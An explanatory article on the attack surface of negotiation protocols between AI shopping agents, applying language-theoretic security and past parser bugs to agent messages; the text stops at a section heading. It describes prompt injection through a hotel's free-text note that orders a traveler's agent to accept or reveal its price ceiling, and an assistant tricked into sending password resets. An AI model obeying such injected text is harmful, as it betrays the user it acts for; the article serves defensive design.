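# Minimizing the attack surface of negotiation protocols between AI agents

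## What do AI agents exchange when they negotiate, and where can an attacker get in?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person or a company. It reads web pages and messages, picks a next step, and carries it out by calling other software. When two agents bargain over a price or a contract, they exchange messages under a negotiation protocol, a set of rules for what the messages look like, what each one means, and who may send which message when. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider's input can affect it. The protocol makes up a large part of a negotiating agent's attack surface because the agent can't bargain without reading messages from a program that works for the other side.

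Agents that shop for people reached a mass market in the fall of 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, and within about six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Some of the chores OpenAI advertises come close to haggling. In one example from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the store's price-match policy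 and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Much of this is still software clicking through websites made for people. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects that to change, and Osmonbekov describes the company's plan for a network in which personal agents deal directly with business agents. Friends and relatives have already begun doing something similar. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) collected posts by users of Instinct, a startup's assistant. One user had told it to ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Hylak wrote that "no one seems to know" how to secure such exchanges.

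### One offer, layer by layer

Suppose a traveler wants three nights in a hotel and has told an agent to pay at most €150 a night and to insist on free cancellation. The hotel has an agent too, whose job is to fill rooms at a good price. After a round or two, the hotel's agent sends this:

```
{
  "type": "offer",
  "arrival": "2027-03-12",
  "nights": 3,
  "price_per_night_eur": 140.00,
  "free_cancellation_until_hours": 48,
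  "note": "Breakfast is included. The rate holds until 18:00 today."
}
```

The offer passes through several layers of software before it becomes a booking. A hostile hotel, or a criminal posing as one, controls something different at each layer.

Transport comes first. It moves the bytes from one machine to the other, usually over an encrypted web connection. Encryption keeps third parties from reading or altering the offer on the way, and a certificate ties the connection to a domain name. Neither protects the traveler from the hotel, which still controls when, how often and how much it sends, and whether it finishes a message. A flood of offers, or a single enormous one, can tie up the traveler's agent before any software has processed a price.

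The encoding is the convention that turns those bytes into named values. The offer above uses JSON, a common text format that puts pairs of names and values inside braces. A value can itself be another set of braces with more pairs inside. A parser is the code that turns the raw message into a structure the program can use. At this layer the hotel controls every byte, so it can send input that no honest sender would produce. It can leave a brace open, nest braces thousands deep, or put two different prices under the same name. If the component that displays the offer keeps the first price and the component that pays keeps the second, the traveler pays a different price from the one they approved.

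Next, the schema lists, in machine-readable form, the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. Suppose the traveler's agent allows arrival on any of the next 366 days, stays of 1 to 30 nights, prices from one cent to €9,999.99, and free cancellation until 0, 24 or 48 hours before arrival. Not counting the note, that schema allows about 33 billion different offers. The set of all messages a program accepts as valid is its input language. A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which messages belong to a language. One rule here would be that the number of nights is a whole number from 1 to 30. A recognizer is code that only decides whether a message belongs to the input language.

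A recognizer for those 33 billion offers can be short, and it can reject a stay of minus two nights before the rest of the program processes it. But the hotel can still send any valid message, including a price of €9,999 or a correctly formatted offer for a room that does not exist.

The note, by contrast, is a free-text field, which accepts arbitrary words even inside an otherwise strict schema. The schema can cap the note's length and restrict its characters, but it can do little else. With a cap of 200 characters and the 95 printable characters of the basic Latin set, the number of possible full-length notes has 396 digits. The bigger problem is that the notes have no fixed meanings. A programmer can decide in advance what the agent should do with each of the 33 billion offers, but not with each note, because a language model reads the notes and may treat any text it reads as something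 to act on.

Prompt injection exploits this with text from an untrusted party that a language model follows as an instruction. A hostile hotel could word its note as an order to accept at once, or to reply with the highest price the traveler would pay. A vulnerable agent would comply, even though every other field in the message had passed its checks.

Removing the note would also remove a good deal of the bargaining. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with no human sign-off on any deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in the market whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, all in ordinary English and without a set negotiation protocol. One buyer's agent talked a folding bike down from $75 to $65 by pointing to its tires and latch.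 A schema with a price field and no room for reasons would have left out that argument. However, the traders were colleagues with $100 each to spend, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, though it names prompt injection as a risk for such markets. It also says that the lack of human oversight does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

The last layer is the action, in which the agent books, pays or replies. Values from the hotel's message, such as the amount and the account to pay, can end up in the call that operates the traveler's wallet, even though the hotel doesn't operate the wallet itself. The possible damage depends on which values the software takes from the message and which it sets itself. Hylak gives the example of Meta's support assistant, which would send a password-reset email for any account to whatever address the person in the chat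 supplied. As Hylak reconstructs it, the underlying tool took both the account and the address as inputs from the assistant. If the surrounding software had set the account itself, the trick could not have worked, whatever anyone typed.

Replies also count as actions. An agent that reveals the €150 ceiling can cost its owner up to €10 a night, even if no payment is misdirected.

Some companies require a person's approval before an agent spends money. Subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). This approval protects the traveler only to the extent that the screen shows the price the agent will actually pay, which is again a problem when two prices share one name.

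### The standards now in use or in preparation

Several published standards cover parts of this path. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the best known. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, lets an agent use outside tools and data, such as the traveler's calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google proposed in April 2025, lets agents communicate and work together, as the traveler's and the hotel's must. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, gives merchants and payment companies signed evidence that a user authorized an agent's purchase. The survey uses a similar trip as an example, in which a user's agent arranges everything with the agents of hotel and train companies, and warns that cooperation across organizations considerably enlarges the attack surface.

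The Personal Agent Protocol is newer and aimed at consumers. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing it with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Its website uses a hotel as an example. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent may see reservations once its user has signed in, and it may book a room with the user's approval. These rules cover what an agent may do but don't specify what the two agents may write to each other while they settle the terms.

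### Business languages before language models

People have been trying to get computers at different firms to trade with each other for half a century. In 1975 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote a proposal for this, later published as *The Common Business Communication Language* (McCarthy, 1982). It started from a 1960s article that imagined a computer telling a purchasing clerk to order pencils. The clerk types out an order, and a second clerk, at the supplier, tells another computer to ship them. McCarthy wanted to remove both clerks so that the computers could deal with each other directly.

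Computers already exchanged data in 1975, but only in limited ways. In the late 1950s, for example, the Social Security Administration had announced a tape format for earnings reports. It allowed one kind of message with a fixed set of parameters, and the agency could dictate the format because it was the only receiver. McCarthy wanted any organization to be able to communicate with any other without prior arrangement. His messages were lists in parentheses, and the first item in each list gave its type. A request for a quote might contain a stock number and a quantity, and the reply might contain a delivery date and a price. The hotel's offer, apart from its note, would fit this form with little change.

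But McCarthy wanted much more than fixed forms. Wherever the language allowed a number or an identifier, it should also allow a phrase, so that a buyer could ask for the same stock number as last week. He found even the purchase order hard to define, because every part of it seemed open to endless elaboration. A customer might want delivery by air but not by a certain airline, unless avoiding that airline delayed the shipment by more than a day. Another might want a truck, and want a competitor not to learn the size and model of the goods. The list notation could easily hold all of this, but it was hard to decide what the language should let people express.

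McCarthy treated security as a distraction. He conceded that strangers' computers would need to authenticate each other and check authorizations, but thought too much attention to this might leave everyone with "a secure method of communication and nothing to say." In a note added in 1998, he called the emphasis on security over content "still a problem."

In the 1990s researchers took up the idea again for what they too called agents, meaning programs that reasoned with explicit rules and facts. A project funded by ARPA, the US defense research agency, produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, or KQML. It was built around performatives, which are named message types that tell the receiver what the sender is doing, such as asking, telling or advertising a service. *KQML* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) lists about two dozen reserved performatives, and any community of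 agents could agree to add more. The performative sat on the outside of the message, in a small, regular structure that software could check. The content inside could be anything, in any representation language, and the programs that routed messages never read it. The note in the hotel's offer has the same structure on a smaller scale.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, standardized a successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). It has 22 message types (FIPA, 2002), several of them for bargaining: call for proposal, propose, accept proposal, and reject proposal. In one worked example, an agent asks another to propose a price for 50 boxes of plums, on condition that the price is below 10. An acceptance can also carry a condition, so an agent offered a meeting at any time on Tuesday can accept for 11 o'clock.

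The standard defines each of the 22 types in formal logic and assumes that an agent that informs another of something believes it to be true. FIPA conceded in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but placed such cases outside the specification's scope. A hotel has an obvious reason to lie about having only one room left, as does a traveler about having a better offer elsewhere. Mainstream agents built on language models do not use FIPA-ACL, according to the engineering school VIPS, though the standard's vocabulary of requesting, proposing, accepting and rejecting recurs in A2A.

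### Which messages should an agent be willing to accept?

One way to identify where an attacker can get in is to look at who can message the agent. When OpenAI let users text their Dots in October 2026, it allowed only the user to do so, which closed the channel to strangers (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). That restriction would not work for negotiation, because the traveler's agent has to hear from hotels it has never dealt with. Dots will also soon be easier to reach, since Keverenge reports that they will have their own email addresses.

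So the agent has to choose based on what the message contains. If it accepts only dates, prices and three cancellation terms, software can check every offer in full, but the hotel cannot propose a late checkout in exchange for skipping breakfast unless someone anticipated that trade and added a field for it. If it accepts any English sentence, both the hotel and an attacker can propose whatever they like. Hylak doubts that strict controls outside the model can keep up, because they would produce so many permission requests that people would switch them off, and expects security to depend more on the models' judgment. Researchers in language-theoretic security, which treats a program's input as a formal language, would instead start with a language small enough for a recognizer to check each message before anything acts on it.

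## Why are richer input languages harder to defend?

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats input checking as a recognition problem, in which a program must decide whether a message belongs to its input language. This is easy for some languages, takes a lot of work for others, and is impossible for the rest.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, December 2011) concludes that simple input languages would improve security immensely, and that nobody can in practice secure a system whose inputs are not simple to parse. The code that runs after a message is checked relies on the message having certain properties, such as a price that is a number. If no method can establish those properties in full, the checks will fail to guarantee something the programmer assumed, and an attacker only has to find it.

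*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011), a longer report from the same group, adds a requirement that matters for contracts. Each program must reject bad messages safely, and two programs that exchange messages must also interpret them identically.

### Five classes of language

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. The hotel's offer from the previous section, without its note, belongs to the lowest class, the regular languages, as does a line such as `OFFER 3 NIGHTS 140.00 EUR`. A finite automaton can recognize either one. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as each character arrives, and has no memory beyond its current state. It can check that the number of nights lies between 1 and 30, but it can't match brackets nested to any depth, because each further level would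 need more states.

The hotel might also want to put conditions inside conditions, as in `if(breakfast, 150, if(parking, 145, 140))`. A deterministic pushdown automaton can handle this. It keeps a stack, a pile of symbols that it can change only at the top, adding a symbol for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. It reads the message once and never has more than one possible next step. The languages these machines recognize are called deterministic context-free languages, or DCFLs. Sassaman and colleagues say that JSON, the format of the hotel's offer, is arguably the closest existing match to what they recommend for exchanging nested data.

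Parsing a context-free language may require guessing. In a contrived example, the hotel's agent lists concessions by letter, B for breakfast and P for parking, and then withdraws them in reverse order with no marker between the two lists, as in `BPPB`. At the second P, a parser that reads from left to right can't tell whether the hotel has started withdrawing concessions or is adding another parking space. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can follow both possibilities. If the hotel separates the lists with a slash, as in `BP/PB`, the parser no longer has to guess, and the language becomes deterministic.

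If an acceptance must repeat the offered terms word for word, and the terms can be any length, the language moves up another class, to context-sensitive. A single stack can't check the repetition because it returns symbols in reverse order. The machine for this class is a linear bounded automaton, which can move back and forth over a working tape about as long as the message.

The recursively enumerable languages are at the top. Recognizing them requires a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. For example, an offer's price field might contain a small program, with the offer counting as valid if the program eventually produces a price. The traveler's agent can run the program, but if no price has come out after an hour, the agent can't tell whether to give up or keep waiting. Determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish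 is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure solves it.

### What a program can decide

A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Two questions that matter for defending an input language become undecidable at different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy.

| Class | Machine | Is this message valid? | Do two grammars define the same language? |
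|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Decidable in one pass with fixed memory | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Deterministic pushdown automaton | Decidable in one pass with a stack | Decidable |
| Context-free | Nondeterministic pushdown automaton | Decidable, but slower in general | Undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Decidable, but often impractical | Undecidable |
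| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If only validity mattered, a designer could use any language up to the context-sensitive ones. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) explains that LangSec stops at DCFLs mainly because of the table's last column. The traveler's agent and the hotel's agent will often run software from different companies. If one agent accepts a message that the other rejects, only one side believes they have a contract. LangSec calls it a parser differential when two parsers read the same message differently. In 2009, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson found more than 20 parser differentials among the libraries that read websites' security certificates.

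Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for DCFLs. Momot and colleagues concede that his method is hardly practical for software developers, but value it as evidence that mechanical checking is possible. Containment, the question of whether every message in one DCFL also belongs to another, is undecidable, so no general procedure can confirm that a new version of a nested offer language still accepts everything the old version did. Sénizergues's proof also does not cover every unambiguous grammar, although the 2011 technical report treats "unambiguous" and "deterministic" as the same thing. In the `BPPB` language, for example, each valid message has only one reading, but a one-pass parser still has to guess where the middle is.

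For contracts, a bigger gap is that equivalent parsers accept the same messages but may interpret them differently. Given the offer `if breakfast then if parking then 150 else 140`, one parser attaches the "else" to parking, so a hotel that provides breakfast without parking gets €140. Another attaches it to breakfast, so the same hotel gets no price at all. A proof of equivalence would not reveal this dispute, because both parsers accept the same messages. It would also miss a disagreement between parsers that keep different prices when a name is repeated. Sassaman and colleagues look for such cases by feeding the same message to two implementations and comparing the resulting structures. This can reveal disagreements but can't rule them out for untested messages.

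The theorem also applies to grammars and automata, but most real parsers are handwritten programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide nontrivial questions about what an arbitrary program computes. LangSec proponents therefore want developers to write the grammar down and generate the parser from it with a tool, or at least make the code follow the grammar rule by rule.

### Weird machines

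An attacker who gets a bad message past the checks may be able to do much more than crash the program. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how hackers discovered this. In a classic attack, a program copies an overlong input past the end of the memory reserved for it and overwrites the address that determines which code runs next. Attackers used this to run code they had sent along with the input. When some systems began blocking code from running in that part of memory, attackers instead strung together fragments of the target's own code, in an order set by the crafted input. The input then worked as a program, with the fragments as its instructions. Hackers call this accidental computer inside the target a weird machine, and Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that it exists.

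Dullien formally defined the term "weird machine" in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) and complained that the LangSec literature often used it vaguely. The definition starts from the machine the developer intended, with its states and the permitted moves between them. The real computer's memory can be in far more states. Some correspond to intended states, some occur briefly during moves between them, and the rest are weird states. Once a bug or hardware fault has put the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its normal moves, and each further input acts as an instruction to a machine nobody designed. An exploit is a program for that machine that violates a security property. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) approaches the subject through compilation, the translation of a program into a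 lower-level language.

Dullien's main example suggests that how hard a program is to defend depends on more than its input language. A small server stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. Dullien wrote it twice, once with a flat array and once with linked lists, in which each entry records the memory address of the next. He then assumed an attacker who could pause the server and flip any one bit of memory outside its registers. With the linked lists, the attacker can extract someone else's secret using one flipped bit and a few ordinary-looking messages. With the flat array, Dullien proved that flipping a bit helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra interactions with an undamaged server would, which is a small gain when there are about four billion possible passwords to guess from.

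Both versions accept the same input language, pairs of 32-bit numbers. A strict grammar can keep an attacker from reaching a weird state through a malformed message, but if the attacker reaches one another way, how much they can do there depends on how the program stores its data. Sassaman and colleagues had already written that even a provably correct parser cannot make a system unexploitable, though they expected it to greatly shrink the reachable attack surface.

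### Check the whole message, then act

LangSec recommends that a program check that the entire message is valid before acting on any part of it. Suppose the traveler's agent instead processes the hotel's offer field by field. It reads three nights at €140, places a hold on €420, and only then finds that the cancellation field contains nonsense. The money is now on hold for an offer the agent should have rejected. Momot and colleagues call this shotgun parsing, because the programmer scatters checks through the code and hopes that one of them will catch bad input.

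In the alternative design, the program first turns the raw text into a structure, then checks it against a complete schema, and only then passes it to the code that books or pays. Some checks, such as verifying a signature, happen later. A valid signature doesn't make a malformed message acceptable, since a genuine hotel can send one too. Whether a message is valid also depends on context, so a well-formed acceptance is invalid if nobody has made an offer.

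Shotgun parsing is one of seven recurring errors in their taxonomy. The table applies each to the hotel's offer.

| Error | What it could look like in an offer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | The agent holds funds before checking the cancellation terms | Finish checking before any processing |
| Input-handling code with more power than it needs | The component that reads dates can also run scripts | Restrict it to reading and checking |
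| Language more complex than a DCFL | The price field contains a program | Design a simpler language |
| Differing interpretations | Two parsers keep different prices under one name | Write a clear specification and generate parsers from it |
| Incomplete specification | No rule settles whether the price includes tax | Define each field's meaning, contents and length |
| Overloaded field | Zero nights means that the dates are flexible | Add a separate field |
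| Permissive processing of invalid input | The agent fills in a missing currency | Reject the message |

To see how much these errors matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed all 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. Of the 35, they attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the library should have rejected.

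The estimate comes from LangSec's own proponents, who judged each bug with hindsight, and it covers only one library. Even so, they blamed none of the 47 bugs on a language more complex than a deterministic context-free language (DCFL). In this sample, the evidence for disciplined checking is much stronger than the evidence for limiting input languages to any particular level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

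### Being liberal in what you accept

The last error in the table was once considered good practice. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early Internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In a 1980 version of this advice, he told them not to object to technical errors if the meaning was still clear.

The meaning of a message is often less clear than it looks. Suppose a hotel writes its price as `140,00`, with the decimal comma usual in much of Europe. Two lenient agents might both try to interpret this rather than reject it, and reach different prices. One treats the comma as a decimal point and reads €140, while the other assumes that commas separate thousands, drops it, and reads €14,000.

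*A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) proposes "Be definite about what you accept" as the replacement. The patch still allows some tolerance. A 1989 standard asked programs to cope with error codes missing from the official list, which Sassaman and colleagues consider safe because a fixed-length code doesn't change how a parser reads the rest of the message. The traveler's agent could treat an unknown room type the same way, declining the offer without misreading the price. Sassaman and colleagues also argue that a message's clarity depends on which other messages the protocol allows, so nobody can judge it in isolation.

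The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the Internet's technical design, came to a similar view in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023). It no longer considers tolerance of unexpected input best practice in all scenarios. Its main concern is that when programs tolerate another program's error, over time every new program has to tolerate it too. For instance, some widely deployed servers dropped encrypted connections whose opening message ended with an empty extension, even though the standard allowed it. Browsers and other clients had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

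Thomson and Schinazi partly credit leniency for the Internet's early growth, when getting imperfect specifications into use mattered more than perfecting them. They now favor setting explicit rules for extending a protocol and continuing to correct both the specification and the software. This advice only works where someone can update the software. They also warn that leniency is particularly harmful in the first implementations of a new protocol, because all later ones inherit their quirks. Protocols between shopping agents are at this early stage.

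### Where the theory and the evidence don't line up

Simple formats have had serious bugs too. Nginx, a popular web server, had one in its handling of messages that arrive in chunks, each preceded by its length. Its parser was an explicit finite automaton, the weakest machine in the hierarchy, and a very similar bug in the rival server Apache had been well understood since 2002. The Nginx bug still took over ten years to find. Momot and colleagues explain that a programmer had written the automaton by hand, with 57 branching statements and the states for all parts of the grammar mixed together, so auditors could not follow it. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on the clarity of the code rather than the class of the language.

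Safer programming languages, such as Java or Rust, are another possible answer to such bugs because they keep programmers from corrupting memory by accident. In Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus called this a real improvement but not a complete solution. A web application can store an unexpected value without corrupting memory and still act on it. The application may even be easier to attack, because a clumsy attempt no longer crashes the system.

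The theory does not treat length fields consistently. Many formats use these fields to state the length of the next part, and the 2011 technical report classifies any such format as at least context-sensitive. The 2012 proposal therefore recommended languages without length fields. Yet Momot and colleagues list Protocol Buffers, a Google format that puts a length before each nested message, among the formats that can stay within the DCFL limit.

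*A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (Ganty, Köpf and Valero, 2016) examines formats in which a length field gives the size of the content that follows. If the length can be any number, no context-free grammar can describe the format, and neither can any finite set of such grammars applied together. If the length field has a fixed size, as in many real protocols, the language is finite and therefore regular. Although the language is regular, a finite automaton for a 16-bit length field needs at least 65,536 states, one for each possible length. A context-free grammar needs only about 300 rules when the content can be any bytes, because it can define long blocks by doubling shorter ones. A block of 16 characters is two blocks of eight, a block of eight is two blocks of four, and so on.

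Suppose again that the traveler's acceptance must copy the offer exactly, this time with a maximum length. The language is regular once more, but now no single context-free grammar describes it compactly. Ganty and colleagues show that several small grammars can describe it together, with a parser checking the message against each. Both the size of the grammars and the number of checks grow only in proportion to the maximum length. Ganty and colleagues used this approach to build a working validator for a large part of HTTP, the protocol of the web.

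The same reasoning calls the whole language hierarchy into question. Any language with a maximum message length is finite, and every finite language is regular. Every real computer has finite memory, so Dullien models all real software as finite-state machines. Strictly speaking, then, the undecidability results don't apply to any message an agent will receive. Momot and colleagues acknowledge that the halting problem is decidable for a machine with limited memory, but answer that deciding it is often impractical. The 65,536 states illustrate the same gap between what is possible in theory and what is practical.

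This supports a weaker claim than the one from 2011. Richer languages take more computation to check and are harder to reason about, sometimes very quickly, but the line between possible and impossible is less sharp than the early papers suggested. Those papers also denied that any "good enough" engineering solution could exist for undecidable problems. An obvious candidate is a time limit, where the traveler's agent could run the program in the price field for one second and reject the offer if no price appears. The cryptocurrency Ethereum similarly charges a fee for each step of the contracts it runs. Momot and colleagues object that the fee put no limit on how complicated a contract's behavior could become, and point to the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on such a contract. A time limit would likewise guarantee that the program stops without making its effects more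 predictable.

By 2020 Bratus was putting the argument in these more modest terms. When Farrow asked whether any parser more complex than a pushdown automaton would be vulnerable, Bratus talked about predictability. A bridge builder knows roughly how much wind to expect, he said, but a parser has to withstand every possible input. He called pushdown automata a "sweet spot" where people have the mathematics to predict what will happen.

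But predicting the parser's behavior isn't always enough. In *LangSec revisited* (2018), Poll separates flaws in processing input from flaws in forwarding it to another system, and finds that LangSec has concentrated on processing. Forwarding flaws can occur even when every parser works correctly. For example, an apostrophe in a guest's surname is harmless in a hotel's booking form. If the hotel's software pastes the name into a database command, however, the apostrophe can end a quotation early, and the database then treats the rest of the name as part of the command. A stricter check on the name won't necessarily help, because the apostrophe belongs there. In his lecture notes *Secure Input Handling* (2024), Poll warns that validating input can be a totally wrong way to tackle some input problems.

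LangSec does have a defense for databases. Dejector, a tool Patterson helped develop in 2005, takes a list of known good commands and cuts the database's grammar down to the rules needed to produce them. It then checks each command after the guest's name has been inserted and before the database runs it. This works because database commands have a formal grammar. The note in the hotel's offer could pass its own check just as easily as the surname, since any text of up to 200 printable characters is valid. That makes the note a regular language, the simplest class. But the software then forwards the note to a language model, which also takes its instructions in ordinary English.

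## What does the record of protocol parser vulnerabilities show?

Most of the best-documented parser bugs involve both a feature that a smaller input language would have left out and a simple check that a programmer forgot. The first is what we would expect if richer input languages are harder to defend, but a programmer can forget a check when parsing any language, so it is hard to say how much the language contributed to these bugs.

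### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL disclosed a bug in how it handled the "heartbeat", a very simple message in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The heartbeat is optional and lets one computer check whether the other is still there. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) specifies a message with four parts: a one-byte type, a two-byte content length, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver has to send back an exact copy of the content.

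The record that carries the message also has a length, and the two lengths must be consistent, but OpenSSL's code never compared them. If a sender announced more content than it had sent, OpenSSL filled the gap in its reply with whatever came next in its memory. OpenSSL (2014) warned that up to 64 kilobytes could leak this way, and the leaked memory might contain passwords or the private key that a website uses to prove its identity. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The researchers found no attacks from before the disclosure in the network traffic they examined, but attempts began within a day of it and came from almost 700 sources.

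Correct code would have prevented Heartbleed. The standard already required receivers to discard a message whose stated length was too large, and other popular TLS libraries either did this or didn't support heartbeats. OpenSSL's patch added the missing check. A smaller message language would also have prevented the bug, since a heartbeat with a fixed amount of content needs no length field.

Most websites also did not need heartbeats. Durumeric and colleagues explain that the feature was meant for a variant of TLS that runs over unreliable connections, and that ordinary TLS can rely on the underlying transport protocol. Yet two days after the disclosure, 60% of encrypted sites still supported it. Administrators could not disable it in a configuration file and had to recompile OpenSSL.

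The Chomsky hierarchy explains little about Heartbleed. The length field has a fixed size, so the format is a regular language by Ganty and colleagues' reasoning, and the missing check was a single comparison. Bratus still classes Heartbleed as a parser bug in the lecture slides *My Favorite Things*. The two lengths determine where one piece of data ends and the next begins, so Bratus thinks the parser should compare them before the program copies anything.

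### Signed documents with two readings

Heartbleed required only one faulty parser, but other failures require two parsers that disagree. *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* (Bratus, Darley and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a disagreement can destroy trust even if both parsers accept the input safely.

Website certificates are the classic example of programs reading the same data differently. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities, checks that an applicant controls the domain name in a request before signing a certificate for it. The certificate standard, X.509, lets the domain name field appear more than once. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) found that OpenSSL returned only the first name, Firefox's library trusted only the last, and Internet Explorer trusted all of them. An authority that relied on OpenSSL could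 therefore check a name the applicant owned and sign a certificate that Firefox would accept for a bank's website.

The encoding caused further disagreements because it offered several ways to write the same value. Internet Explorer's library recognized some irregular versions of the label that marks a domain name, while most other software treated them as unknown. The authorities can't verify most of what the name may contain, such as a city or a department, so they ignore labels they don't recognize instead of rejecting them.

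The failed assumption was that the authority and the browser would see the same name. A format that allowed only one domain name, written only one way, would have prevented the disagreement. *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) recommends DER, an existing encoding that permits only one form for each value, though DER alone would not determine which of several names counts. Correct code was harder to define here than with Heartbleed because no single program was clearly at fault. Kaminsky and colleagues divided the repairs among browser makers, certificate authorities and the maintainers of cryptographic libraries, and thought that the first two might need to agree on a policy for multiple names.

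Android had a similar problem, which became known in 2013 as the "Master Key" bug. An Android app arrives as a signed Zip archive. In *Android Bug Superior to Master Key*, saurik writes that Android used one unzipping program, written in Java, to verify the signatures and another, written in C++, to extract the files. If an archive contained two files with the same name, Android could check one and install the other, so an attacker could change what an app did without invalidating its signature. NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Android 1.6 through 4.2 as affected. The hotel's offer with two prices under one name would fail in the same way.

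A rule against duplicate file names would have prevented the Master Key bug, but not the one that saurik wrote about next. Android's code read many of the archive's unsigned 16-bit numbers as signed, so large values became negative. Bratus attributes the mismatch to Java's lack of unsigned integers. The first fixes kept separate parsers for verification and installation. The final fix, which Bratus considers the right one, used the same parser for both.

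The most recent case concerns SAML, a standard that lets people sign in to many services with one account. The identity provider, which manages the account, produces a document containing a statement of who has signed in. The document is in XML, a text format that marks each piece of data with named tags. It travels through the user's own browser, so it needs a signature to stop the user from changing the name. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the statement, puts the fingerprint in a separate block, and signs that block rather than the statement itself. The receiving service must then check that the signature fits the block and that the fingerprint fits the statement.

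Several popular products leave these checks to the ruby-saml library, which contained two XML parsers. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that the library verified the signature on the block one parser found, but took the fingerprint from the block the other found. If the parsers read the document differently, both checks could pass on different blocks, and the statement of identity could be forged. Anyone with one valid signature from an organization could sign in as any of its users.

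Two researchers each found a different way to make the parsers disagree. GitHub Security Lab traces one to the handling of document type declarations, which let an XML document define parts of its own structure, and the other to namespaces, which keep tags from different vocabularies apart. Sending a signed username requires neither feature, and GitHub mentions using a simpler standard as one possible solution. But GitHub also says the library would have been safe, even with two parsers, if it had taken the fingerprint from the block whose signature it had just verified.

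But the code was hard to get right. The second researcher's discovery made the defenses planned against the first researcher's useless. The repaired version, released in March 2025, kept both parsers because removing one would have broken other programs that used the library. That December, GitLab's *Ruby-saml has a SAML authentication bypass due to namespace handling (parser differential)* (2025) warned that the fix for one of the flaws was incomplete in versions up to 1.12.4, though version 1.18.0 was safe. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* describes more parser inconsistencies in SAML libraries for Ruby and PHP, and attributes them to the standard's complexity and its outdated XML foundations. Correct code could have prevented each flaw, but the repeated failures suggest that a simpler format would have been a more reliable defense.

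### Two lengths for one web request

HTTP lets a sender transmit a message in chunks before it knows the total size. The Nginx bug was in the code that reads each chunk's length, a hexadecimal number. Bratus and colleagues explain in *The Bugs We Have to Kill* that very large lengths came out negative, as they had in Apache. Capping the number of digits or converting them correctly would have prevented both bugs. Since two separate teams made the same mistake, the format probably makes it easy to make.

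A sender who knows the total size can state it at the start instead. If a request gives its length both ways, two servers that handle it in turn may use different lengths and disagree about where the request ends, even if both do their arithmetic correctly. The second server can then treat the leftover text as the start of another request, perhaps one from a different user. Security researchers call this HTTP request smuggling, and attackers use it to get requests past the first server's checks. Allowing only one way to state the length would prevent the problem, as would requiring every server to reject requests that use both.

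### A programming language behind a web page

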